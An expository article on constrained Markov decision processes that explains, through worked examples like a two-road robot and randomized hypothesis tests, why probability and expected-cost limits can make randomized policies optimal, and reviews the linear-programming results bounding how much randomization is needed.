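# Why constraints on probability and expected cost can require randomized policies

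## Constrained decision problems and a two-road example

In a constrained decision problem, someone chooses actions under uncertainty to maximize one thing, such as profit or speed, while keeping others, such as energy use or the risk of an accident, within stated limits. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the examples of a government that wants to slow an epidemic without stopping the economy and self-driving car software that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. When the limits apply to averages or probabilities, the best way to act sometimes includes a random choice. The agent may have to take one action with probability one half and another the rest of the time, because any rule without randomness either achieves less of the objective or breaks a limit. Without the limits, randomness is unnecessary. This difference matters for reinforcement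 learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards, because many researchers in the field assume that a single reward signal can express any goal.

### The model and its policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state s, the agent picks an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the system moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). For a delivery robot, the state could be its position and battery charge, the action its next turn, and the reward the fee for a parcel. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) lists inventory control, maintenance, healthcare and credit management among the model's uses.

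A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each situation. A randomized policy (many papers say "stochastic") assigns each action a probability, π(a|s), and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while other policies may also use the time or the whole history. Either kind can be deterministic or randomized. Researchers who verify software use different terms. For example, *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) uses "strategy" for policy, "pure" for deterministic and "memoryless" for stationary.

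To compare policies, the agent's designer needs a single number for each. The common choice is the expected discounted return, which is the average, over many runs, of the rewards added up along a run, with later rewards counting for less:

R(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the run never ends.

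If the only goal is to maximize R(π), randomizing gains nothing. Feinstein and colleagues give the intuition that the value of a random action is a weighted average of the values of the actions that might be drawn, so it cannot exceed the largest of those values. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state.

### Limits on averages and limits on probabilities

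A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s,a) to the model, with its own expected total C(π), and a budget b. The problem becomes

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b.

A policy is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and a constrained optimum is a policy with the highest R among feasible policies. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint and count this one, the expected-cost constraint, among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to the cost total having the same form as the reward total, so that much of the existing theory still applies. The constraint limits only the average cost, so a budget of 5 allows a policy under which half the runs cost 10 and the other half cost nothing.

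Often the designer cares about an event instead of a running total. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, take the case of an automated vehicle in a warehouse that has to get to a loading dock without hitting a worker, and should use as little battery as it can. Chance plays a part in how the workers move, so the designer sets a threshold p for the probability of success:

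Pr(the run reaches the goal and enters no unsafe state on the way) ≥ p.

This is a reach-avoid constraint. It constrains an average, because the probability of success is the expected score when each run scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, turn this into an ordinary reward. They assume that a run which enters the goal set or the unsafe set never leaves it, and give a reward of 1 for every step in the goal set. The long-run average reward per step then equals the probability of reaching the goal.

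A limit on the probability of danger is not equivalent to a limit on the expected number of dangerous steps, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose that a policy enters a danger zone in 5% of runs and stays there for ten steps each time. The probability of ever being in danger is 0.05, but the expected number of dangerous steps is 0.5, so the policy meets a limit of 0.1 on the probability but violates the same limit on the expected count. The expected count can never be smaller than the probability, so any policy that meets a limit on the count also meets the same limit on the probability. Wachi and colleagues describe work that limits the count for this reason, because constraints on the probability are hard to handle directly. However, this substitution can exclude good policies that meet the probability limit.

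A third kind of limit, a chance constraint on cumulative cost, requires the total cost of a run to stay within b with probability at least p. The policy whose runs cost 10 or 0 with equal probability meets an average budget of 5, but only half its runs stay within 5, so it fails any chance constraint with b = 5 and p above 0.5.

### The occupancy measure

There is a way of describing a policy that makes all expected totals easy to compare. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the agent takes each action in each state. More exactly, x(s,a) is the total expected discounted time that the agent spends on the pair (s,a), multiplied by 1−γ so that the numbers add up to 1:

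x(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

The return depends on the policy only through these numbers. Writing out the expectation and collecting the terms for each pair gives

(1−γ) R(π) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ Σₐ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) r(s,a)

= Σₛ Σₐ x(s,a) r(s,a).

The last line is a sum of the occupancies weighted by the rewards, so it is linear in x. The same two lines hold with a cost c in place of r, so every expected discounted total is linear in the occupancy measure.

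Suppose the agent randomly picks one of two policies before the run, the first with probability q, and follows it to the end. The mixture's occupancy measure is q times that of the first policy plus 1−q times that of the second, and its expected reward and expected cost are averages with the same weights. If each policy is plotted as a point, with expected reward on one axis and expected cost on the other, the mixtures form the line segment between the two points.

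An occupancy measure x can also be turned back into a stationary policy. Dividing x(s,a) by the total occupancy of state s gives the probability of taking action a there, and the resulting policy has occupancy measure x. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this rule to recover a policy from the solution of a linear program over occupancy measures. So in a discounted problem with expected-cost constraints, the agent never needs memory, though it may need to randomize. This result depends partly on the discount. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) notes that a stationary policy can typically match the occupancy measure of any other policy only if there is a discount factor or the MDP has a special structure. Reach-avoid problems usually have no discount, since a success counts in full whenever it occurs.

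### Two roads

A robot must choose between two roads to its goal. The fast road has an average reward of 10 per trip, including failed trips, and gets the robot there safely with probability 0.80. The slow road has an average reward of 4 and always gets it there safely. The owner requires a success probability of at least 0.90.

There are only two deterministic policies. Always taking the fast road is infeasible because its success probability, 0.80, is below the required 0.90. Always taking the slow road is feasible and earns 4. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin before each trip and takes the fast road on heads, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and its probability of success is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.90. This randomized policy meets the requirement exactly and earns 3 more on average than the best feasible deterministic policy.

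The robot can bias the coin to take the fast road with any probability q. The occupancy measure of its one decision is then the pair (q, 1−q), the expected value is 4 + 6q, and the probability of success is 1 − 0.2q.

| Probability of the fast road | Expected value | Probability of success | Meets 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | yes |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 0.95 | yes |
| 0.50 | 7 | 0.90 | yes, exactly |
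| 0.75 | 8.5 | 0.85 | no |
| 1 | 10 | 0.80 | no |

With safety on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis, the fast road is the point (0.80, 10) and the slow road is the point (1.00, 4). Mixtures of the two fill the segment between them. The safety requirement rules out every point to the left of the vertical line at 0.90. The highest point still allowed on the segment is (0.90, 7), which a fair coin achieves and no deterministic policy does. The fair coin is the only optimum because a smaller probability q of taking the fast road earns less and a larger q is infeasible.

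The coin is useful because the robot has no single road that does as well. A third road with a success probability of 0.90 would be better than the coin if its value were 8, but worse if its value were 6. With only the original two roads, the best policy depends on the required success probability. If the requirement is 0.80 or below, the robot can always take the fast road, and if it is 1.00, the robot must always take the slow one. For any requirement in between, the best policy is to flip a suitably weighted coin.

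Randomization can be necessary even without a trade-off between value and safety. Etessami and colleagues give an MDP with a single choice among three actions and two target states. The first action reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and never the second, the second action reaches the second target with probability 0.8 and never the first, and the third action reaches each target with probability 0.5. Suppose the agent must reach the first target with probability at least 0.25 and wants to reach the second as often as possible. The best single action is the third, which reaches the second target with probability 0.5. Choosing between the second and third actions with equal probability reaches the first target with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.65.

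The success probability of 0.90 describes the policy before the coin toss, or the share of successes over many trips. Once the coin has come up heads, the robot is on a road with a success probability of 0.80. If the owner wanted 0.90 to hold after the toss as well, no mixture would help. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) makes this point about a stricter constraint, which must hold at every step against the worst case. Mixing a safe action with a violating one brings the average at the current step within the limit, but the constraint is violated at the next step whenever the agent has drawn the violating action. The paper also notes that under a constraint on the average, such a mixture can be strictly better than any single action.

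Whether the robot needs to randomize also depends on where its trips start. Suppose that half of them start from a second depot, where the only road is perfectly safe. The robot can now take the fast road every time it leaves the first depot and still succeed with probability 0.90 over all trips, though neither of the original roads has changed. Szepesvári gives a similar example with two states. An agent that starts on the left can stay there or move right, and moving earns 1 in reward but −1 on a second scale, whose average must not fall below zero. Starting on the right earns 1 on both scales, and only the first step counts. If three quarters of the runs start on the left, the best stationary policy stays there with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5 on average, against 0.25 for the only feasible deterministic policy. If half the runs or fewer start on the left, the agent can move every time.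 The best policy therefore depends on the mix of starts, whereas an MDP without constraints has one policy that is best from every start.

### What the example leaves open

The robot makes one decision under one limit, and one coin flip is enough. A real controller passes through thousands of states under several limits at once, and the two-road example doesn't show how many of the controller's choices would have to be random. Perhaps none would, if something else can replace the coin flip. A robot that takes the fast road on odd days and the slow road on even days has the same averages over a year as one that flips a coin each day.

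Penalizing failures cannot make the fair coin the only optimal policy. At a penalty of 30 per failed trip, the two roads tie, so every mixture of them is optimal, and at any other penalty one road is better. Penalties do work for a requirement never to fail. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in deterministic systems some finite penalty, and any larger one, makes the optimal controllers safe wherever failure is avoidable, without loss of performance on the constrained task. It is harder to say whether any reward can do the same for a requirement of 0.90.

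Even if tossing a coin is mathematically the better policy, the robot's owner would have to answer for a crash on the fast road. The owner would have to explain that a safe road was open and that the robot passed it up because the coin came up heads. The figures 7 and 0.90 don't determine whether anyone should accept that explanation.

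## Randomized tests and linear programs, 1933 to 1970

The two-road robot maximizes an average while keeping a probability within a limit. Statisticians have the same problem when they test a hypothesis. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it a few times, and then either rejects or retains the hypothesis that it is fair. The tester wants the test to have high power, which is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis if the coin is biased. The tester also sets a limit, called the level, on the probability of rejecting the hypothesis if the coin is fair. The level is often 0.05.

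### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson worked out which test has the most power at a given level. They doubted that probability theory could show whether any single hypothesis was true. They treated a test as a rule of behaviour that might reject true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times over the long run. Their limit therefore applies to an average over many uses, as the robot's does.

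Let p₀(x) be the probability of data x if the hypothesis is true and p₁(x) its probability under a specific alternative. The lemma states that the most powerful test rejects when

p₀(x) ≤ k p₁(x),

where the tester chooses the constant k so that the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis equals the level.

For the proof, let w be the set of data for which this test rejects, and let v be the rejection set of any other test at the same level. Because the levels are equal, the part of w outside v and the part of v outside w have equal probability under p₀. Every point in the first part satisfies p₁ ≥ p₀/k, and every point in the second satisfies p₁ < p₀/k because it lies outside w. The first part therefore has at least as much probability under p₁ as the second, so the test with rejection set w has at least as much power as the other.

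Neyman and Pearson assumed that the data vary continuously, so their argument involves no randomization. The tester can adjust the cutoff k until the probability of a false rejection exactly equals the significance level. With discrete data, that probability jumps as k changes and may skip the significance level.

### Ten tosses at level 0.05

A fair coin tossed ten times produces each of the 1,024 possible sequences with equal probability. One sequence has ten heads, 10 have nine and 45 have eight. A test that rejects at nine or ten heads has a false-rejection probability of 11/1,024, or about 0.011, which is about a fifth of the permitted 0.05. If the test also rejects at eight heads, the probability rises to 56/1,024, or about 0.055, which exceeds the limit. Because the number of heads is discrete, no cutoff gives exactly 0.05.

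The most powerful test rejects at nine or ten heads and, at eight heads, rejects with a probability φ that uses up the rest of the limit:

11/1,024 + φ × 45/1,024 = 0.05, so φ = (51.2 − 11)/45 ≈ 0.893.

The table compares the fair coin with one that lands heads 80% of the time.

| Heads | Probability if fair | Probability if biased | Ratio, biased to fair | Probability of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
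| 10 | 0.001 | 0.107 | 110 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.268 | 27.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.302 | 6.9 | 0.893 |
| 7 | 0.117 | 0.201 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 6 or fewer | 0.828 | 0.121 | below 0.5 | 0 |

Rejecting at a given number of heads adds the probability in the second column to the chance of a false rejection, which the level caps, and adds the probability in the third column to the power. The tester should therefore include outcomes in order of the ratio of the third column to the second, starting with ten heads and then nine. That leaves about 0.039 of the level, but always rejecting at eight heads would use 0.044, so the tester rejects at random with probability 89.3% when eight heads occur. The ratio rises with the number of heads for any coin biased towards heads, so the same test is best against all of them.

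The randomized test has power 0.646, against 0.376 for the test that rejects only at nine or ten heads. Without randomizing, a tester can reach power 0.409 and stay within the level by rejecting at eight or ten heads but not at nine, though that rule would be hard to defend. *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing* (2024) notes that most powerful tests require randomization only when the data are discrete, and that statisticians rarely use it in practice.

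The order of the tosses can replace most of the randomness, because once the number of heads is known, the order gives no further information about the coin's bias. Habiger and Rudra (2026), in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values*, show this for five tosses at level 0.1, where the usual test rejects at five heads and, with probability 0.44, at four. Their alternative also rejects at five heads, but it always rejects for two of the five sequences with four heads and rejects with probability 0.2 for a third. It has the same level and power. With ten tosses at level 0.05, the tester can choose in advance 40 of the 45 sequences with eight heads for which to always reject. To reach the level exactly, the tester then needs a random draw for only one of the 1,024 possible sequences, which is rejected with probability 0.2.

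The geometry of the two roads also applies to tests. *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma* (2026) gives an example with three possible observations, a, b and c, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the hypothesis and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under the alternative. Rejecting only at c gives a false-rejection probability of 0.2 and a probability of 0.5 of missing the alternative. Rejecting at b as well changes these to 0.5 and 0.2. If the level is 0.35, the best test always rejects at c and rejects at b half the time. Both error probabilities are 0.35, which is the midpoint of the segment between the two deterministic tests.

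### From tests to controlled Markov chains

The ten-toss problem is a linear program, which means maximizing a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities. Its eleven unknowns are the probabilities of rejecting at 0, 1, …, 10 heads. Each lies between 0 and 1, and both the power and the false-rejection probability are weighted sums of them.

George Dantzig worked on the Neyman–Pearson lemma before he proposed the simplex method for solving linear programs in 1947. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1981) recalls that his thesis under Neyman at Berkeley was on two unsolved problems he had mistaken for homework. One concerned the lemma, and in later terms, he had proved that Lagrange multipliers exist for a linear program with a continuum of unknowns, each between 0 and 1. He says the geometry of that thesis gave him the insight that the simplex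 method would be efficient.

A test involves one decision, but a warehouse manager has to decide every week how much to order. The standard method for such problems in the 1950s was Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow. Manne (1959), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, proposed a linear program instead. The unknowns are the joint probabilities xᵢⱼ that the system is in state i and the manager takes decision j, over an infinite horizon. Manne applied the method to inventory control in the published version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960). He wasn't sure it would save computing time, but found the link between two separate fields interesting either way.

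Manne's unknowns allow randomized policies, since several decisions j can have positive probability in the same state i. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note in the same issue, proved that some optimal solution doesn't randomize. Wolfe and Dantzig's *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain* (1959) gave a proof by counting. They minimized the long-run average cost of a chain in which the manager chooses, for each state, one of several distributions over the next state. Their program has one balance equation per state, which sets the probability of being in the state equal to the probability of entering it. One more equation makes the probabilities add up to 1.

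A linear program that has a solution also has one in which the columns of coefficients for the positive unknowns are linearly independent. Suppose that this solution visits m of the states. An unvisited state has no departures, and its arrivals have probability zero, so its balance equation drops out. The m balance equations of the visited states add up to 0 = 0, so one of them is redundant. Adding the equation for the total gives at most m independent equations, so at most m unknowns can be positive. Every visited state needs at least one positive unknown, so each has exactly one, and the policy is deterministic. A limit on a second cost adds an equation, so the argument no longer rules out a second action in some state.

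Manne worked with long-run averages, as did Wolfe and Dantzig. In *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, d'Epenoux (1963) extended the approach to discounted costs. Derman (1962) showed for several control problems that the optimal rules belong to a subclass of all possible rules, and that linear programming finds them. In *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, Derman and Klein (1965) pointed out that a linear program can take many side constraints that dynamic programming handles with difficulty. Dynamic programming chooses the best action in each state separately, but a limit on total cost ties the states together, because incurring more cost in one leaves less for the others. A linear program can include this limit as one more constraint. According to Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, additional constraints were one of the main elements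 of Derman's 1970 book on finite Markov decision processes, alongside average rewards and applications.

### The program for discounted totals

In the terms of the first section, the unknowns are the occupancies x(s,a), one for each state and action. Let μ(s) be the probability that a run starts in state s. The program is

maximize Σₛ Σₐ x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to

Σₐ x(s′,a) = (1−γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a), for every state s′,

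Σₛ Σₐ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1−γ) b,

x(s,a) ≥ 0, for every s and a.

The objective is the expected discounted return multiplied by 1−γ, and the limit in the cost constraint is the budget multiplied by the same factor. A problem with several costs has one such constraint for each.

The equations in the middle are the flow equations. The left side is the total occupancy of state s′. On the right, the first term counts runs that start in s′, and the second counts arrivals from any state, including s′ itself, discounted by one step. Adding the equations over all states gives Σx = (1−γ) + γ Σx, so the flow equations already make the occupancies sum to 1.

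The division described in the first section turns a solution into a policy:

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σₐ′ x(s,a′).

If the agent never visits s, the denominator is zero and the policy can choose any action there. In a state the agent does visit, actions with zero occupancy get probability zero, so the policy is random only if at least two actions have positive occupancy.

*Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-values Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) uses a separate unknown xₜ(s,a) for each step t of a problem with a fixed number of steps. The flow equations link the probabilities at one step to those at the next without a discount. The resulting policy may depend on time, since the division is done separately for each step.

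### Why stationary randomized policies suffice

An agent in a discounted problem with expected-cost constraints never needs memory, because every policy, even one that depends on the whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy. The proof below follows *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* but uses a more elementary last step.

Take any policy, however it uses the past, and let x be its occupancy measure. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so for every t

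Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s′) = Σₛ Σₐ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) P(s′|s,a).

Multiplying both sides by (1−γ)γᵗ⁺¹, summing over t and adding the term for the starting state gives the flow equations. So x satisfies them, even though the policy has memory.

Now write d(s) = Σₐ x(s,a) for the occupancy of state s and define a stationary policy π by the division above. Then x(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s). Let P_π(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a) be the probability of moving from s to s′ under π. The flow equations become

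d(s′) = (1−γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ d(s) P_π(s′|s).

The policy π has state occupancies of its own, d_π, and they satisfy the same equation, because π is a policy too. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the starting term, so the difference e = d − d_π satisfies

e(s′) = γ Σₛ e(s) P_π(s′|s).

Taking absolute values and summing over s′ gives Σ|e| ≤ γ Σ|e|, because the probabilities P_π(s′|s) sum to 1 over s′. Since γ is less than 1, e is zero in every state. So d = d_π, and the occupancy of each pair, d(s) π(a|s), is the same under both policies. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward and the same expected costs.

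The second half of the proof uses only the flow equations and x ≥ 0, so it applies to any feasible solution of the program. Every such solution is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, and an optimal solution gives a policy that is optimal among all policies that satisfy the constraints, including those with memory.

For example, a machine starts at one site and can move once, permanently, to another. Its policy is to toss a fair coin at the first step, move on heads, and never move on tails. This policy isn't stationary, because it treats the first step differently from later ones. With γ = 0.9, the occupancy of staying at the first site is 0.5 and that of moving is 0.05, so the division gives a probability of 0.05/0.55 = 1/11. A stationary policy that moves with probability 1/11 at every step has the same occupancies. But the original policy moves the machine at the first step or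 never, while the stationary policy moves it at the eleventh step on average. The proof covers expected totals, so one policy could still meet a limit on the probability of a long stay while the other breaks it.

The example also shows why the discount matters. As γ approaches 1, the matching probability, (1−γ)/(2−γ), shrinks to zero. For long-run averages, no stationary policy matches the coin-tossing policy. A stationary policy that never moves spends all its time at the first site, and one that moves with any positive probability eventually stays at the second, whereas the coin-tossing policy splits its time evenly between them on average. In *A property of sequential control processes*, Strauch and Veinott (1966) cite Derman's earlier result that, for such averages, it is enough to consider policies that choose a deterministic stationary rule at random before the start. They add that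 for any such policy, some rule without the initial draw gives the same probabilities.

Dufour and Genadot (2019), in *A convex programming approach for discrete-time Markov decision processes*, describe further difficulties with undiscounted totals. Occupancies can be infinite, and the flow equations can have solutions that belong to no policy. For instance, if a state leads only to itself and the agent never reaches it, its equation without a discount is x = x, which any number satisfies. With a discount the equation is x = γx, so x must be zero. Dufour and Genadot nevertheless prove that, under continuity and compactness conditions and with some slack in the constraints, stationary randomized policies come as close to the best achievable reward as any others.

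### The two roads as a linear program

The two-road problem needs two states, the depot and a final state in which nothing more happens. Write x_F and x_S for the occupancies of taking the fast and the slow road from the depot, and x_D for that of the final state. The rewards are 10 and 4. The cost of a road is its probability of failure, 0.2 for the fast road and 0 for the slow one, and the budget is 0.1. With γ = 0.9 the program is

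maximize 10 x_F + 4 x_S

subject to

x_F + x_S = 0.1,

x_D = 0.9 (x_F + x_S + x_D),

0.2 x_F ≤ 0.01,

x_F, x_S, x_D ≥ 0.

The second equation gives x_D = 0.9 whichever road the robot takes. The cost row limits x_F to 0.05, and since the fast road has the higher reward, the optimum is x_F = 0.05 and x_S = 0.05. Dividing by the depot's total occupancy of 0.1 gives each road a probability of one half, which is the fair coin. The objective equals 0.7, or 7 after division by 1−γ. The policy does not depend on γ, because all rewards and costs arise at the first step.

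The program also gives the rate at which relaxing the safety requirement increases the value. If the owner allowed a failure probability of 0.11 instead of 0.10, the robot could take the fast road with probability 0.55 and earn 7.3, which is 0.3 more. The rate is therefore 30 per unit of failure probability, which is also the penalty at which the two roads tie. This rate is a dual variable of the program. Kushner and Kleinman, who derived linear programs for controlled Markov chains with constraints on the states around 1970, interpreted such variables in terms of control.

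The cost constraint shortens the segment between the two roads, as the safety requirement did in the first section. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at an end of a segment, and the new end, (0.05, 0.05), represents choosing between the roads with a fair coin.

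## How many random choices an optimum needs, 1980s and 1990s

When a problem has one limit on an expected cost, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state and follows a fixed rule in all the others, even if there are thousands of states. With K limits, some optimal policy uses at most K more actions than a deterministic policy, which uses one per state. Several researchers proved versions of this theorem between 1985 and 1999. Each version makes assumptions about discounting or about how the states connect, and reach-avoid problems can violate those assumptions.

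### Counting equations and positive unknowns

The proof extends the count that Wolfe and Dantzig used for problems without constraints. The discounted linear program over occupancies now has K cost constraints. Each becomes an equation when we add an unknown uₖ ≥ 0 for the amount by which the policy's cost falls below the limit. If the program has a solution, it again has a corner solution, meaning one whose positive unknowns have linearly independent columns. Suppose that the policy from this corner solution visits m states.

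The flow equations of unvisited states drop out, as in the earlier count. The positive unknowns can then have nonzero coefficients only in the remaining m flow equations and the K cost equations. At most m + K columns with nonzero entries only in these rows can be linearly independent, so at most m + K unknowns are positive. Each of the m visited states needs at least one positive occupancy, which leaves at most K for additional actions.

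Any unused budget is itself a positive unknown and takes up one of the K places. Therefore only binding constraints, those whose whole budget the policy uses, can add an action. A single binding constraint adds at most one action, so at most one state randomizes, and it does so between two actions.

The bound does not grow with the number of states. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* models a pendulum standing at the surface of a body of water, with 2,500 states, seven possible torques and two constraints, one on time under water and one on energy. The theorem implies that this problem has an optimal policy that uses a single torque in at least 2,498 of the states. Other optimal policies may randomize more.

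### Three roads and two limits

Two constraints can require a robot to choose randomly among three actions in one place. Suppose the robot from the first section can also take a steep road, which is safe but drains the battery.

| Road | Value | Probability of failure | Battery use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Steep | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The owner allows a failure probability of at most 0.1 and an average battery use of at most 4. If the robot takes the fast road with probability f and the steep road with probability h, the expected value is 4 + 6f + 4h. The failure limit requires 0.2f ≤ 0.1, and the battery limit requires 2 + 8h ≤ 4. The expected value rises with both f and h, so the only optimum is f = 0.5 and h = 0.25, and the robot takes the slow road with the remaining probability of 0.25. The expected value is then 8.

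No policy that uses fewer roads does as well. Without the steep road, the robot can earn at most 7, and without the fast road, at most 5. If it drops the slow road, it has to take the steep one at least half the time, so its average battery use is at least 6. The slow road is the only one that stays within both limits on its own, and it earns 4.

The linear program for this problem has two flow equations and two cost equations. Its solution reaches the bound because it has four positive unknowns, one for each road and one for the final state. In a larger problem, the two additional actions could instead belong to different states, with the policy mixing two actions in each.

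If the owner raises the battery limit to 7, the robot divides its trips evenly between the fast road and the steep road. It uses 6 units on average and earns 9, so the battery limit no longer binds and one additional action is enough. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) similarly refines the count of additional actions for a network of sensors, where only linearly independent binding constraints add to it.

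### The theorems and their assumptions

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, reached the result for one constraint by a different route. They had in mind computer and communication systems, which handle so many jobs in a short time that discounting hardly matters. So they maximized a long-run average reward subject to a limit α on a long-run average cost. They combined the reward r and the cost c into a single reward r − λc, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, and studied the deterministic policies that are best for it. As λ rises, the average cost of the best policy never increases. If that cost equals α for some λ, the policy solves the constrained problem. Otherwise the cost drops from above α to below it at some critical λ, where two deterministic policies, one on each side of the limit, are equally good for r − λc.

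Beutler and Ross let the controller toss a biased coin at every step to choose between these two policies. The average cost of this mixture changes continuously with the bias, so some bias gives exactly α. They warn that the mixture's average cost is not simply the weighted average of the two policies' costs, because tossing the coin at every step also changes how often the system visits each state.

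This policy may randomize wherever the two deterministic policies disagree. In a note added in proof, Beutler and Ross announced that randomizing in one state is enough. One way to see this is to change the higher-cost policy into the lower-cost one, one state at a time. Every policy along the way uses only actions that are best at the critical Lagrange multiplier, so all of them are equally good at that multiplier. The cost starts above α and ends below it. If none of these policies has cost exactly α, a change in some single state moves the cost from above α to below it, and the controller only has to randomize between the old and new actions in that state.

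They assumed finitely many states, a compact set of actions (such as a closed interval of speeds), and one state that the system can reach from every other state under every deterministic policy. They also assumed that some policy costs strictly less than α. If the lowest achievable cost is exactly α, the critical price can be infinite, in which case their method does not find the optimum.

*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) extended the result to K limits on long-run averages. An optimal policy needs at most K actions beyond one per state, so the controller never has to randomize in more than K states. Ross assumed finitely many states and actions and a unichain model, in which every deterministic policy leads to a single group of states that the system keeps returning to. *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints*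 (1994) proved the same bound for countably many states, under very general conditions.

Discounted totals require no assumption about how the states connect. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) allows countably many states, compact action sets, continuous transition probabilities and upper semicontinuous rewards. If any policy satisfies the paper's M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* covers the number of randomizations for finite models with discounted costs. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies Altman's theorems to trials that assign each patient a treatment based on earlier results. Because a trial has a fixed number of patients, the paper first rewrites the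 problem as an infinite-horizon discounted one.

A policy that randomizes in only a few states may still randomize indefinitely, because the system can keep returning to those states. Feinberg and Shwartz showed that another optimal policy avoids this. It may randomize and change with time at first, but from some step onward it is deterministic and stationary. Randomization adds at most M actions in total, and dependence on time adds at most M more. They had shown in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* (1995) that an optimal policy that is deterministic after some step also exists when the objective and the constraints combine totals with different discount factors.

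Reach-avoid problems have no discount, and their models are not unichain, because a run can end permanently in either the goal or the unsafe set. Omidi and colleagues give an example with three states. From the start, the agent can wait or make an attempt. An attempt leaves it at the start with probability 0.9, and otherwise takes it to the unsafe state with probability β and to the goal with probability 1 − β. Suppose β = 0.1 and the probability of ever being unsafe must be at most 0.09. A stationary policy that makes attempts with any positive probability will eventually leave the start, so it ends in the unsafe state with probability 0.1, which exceeds the limit. The only feasible stationary policy always waits, so it never reaches the goal.

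Suppose an agent chooses once, at the beginning, either to keep trying (with probability 0.9) or to wait forever (with probability 0.1). It ends up unsafe with probability 0.09 and reaches the goal with probability 0.81. As β and the limit shrink together, the gap between this policy and the best stationary one approaches 1. Most of the gain comes from memory rather than randomness, since an agent that makes up to 21 attempts and then waits forever also meets the limit and reaches the goal with probability 0.80.

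### The optimum depends on where runs start

The starting distribution matters in a constrained MDP, although it is irrelevant to the description of an ordinary one, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes. The general case of Szepesvári's left-right example, from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows how the optimum changes with the starting distribution.

Let b be the probability that a run starts on the left, and p the probability that the agent stays there. Moving right earns 1 in reward and −1 on the second scale, and starting on the right earns 1 on both, so the two averages are

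reward: b(1−p) + (1−b)

second scale: −b(1−p) + (1−b), which must be at least 0.

The constraint gives 1−p ≤ (1−b)/b, or p ≥ (2b−1)/b. The reward falls as p rises, so for b above one half the only optimal stationary policy stays with probability

p = (2b−1)/b.

At this value, b(1−p) equals 1−b, so the expected reward is 2(1−b). The best feasible deterministic policy always stays and earns 1−b, half as much.

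| Probability b of starting on the left | Best probability of staying | Expected reward | Best deterministic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

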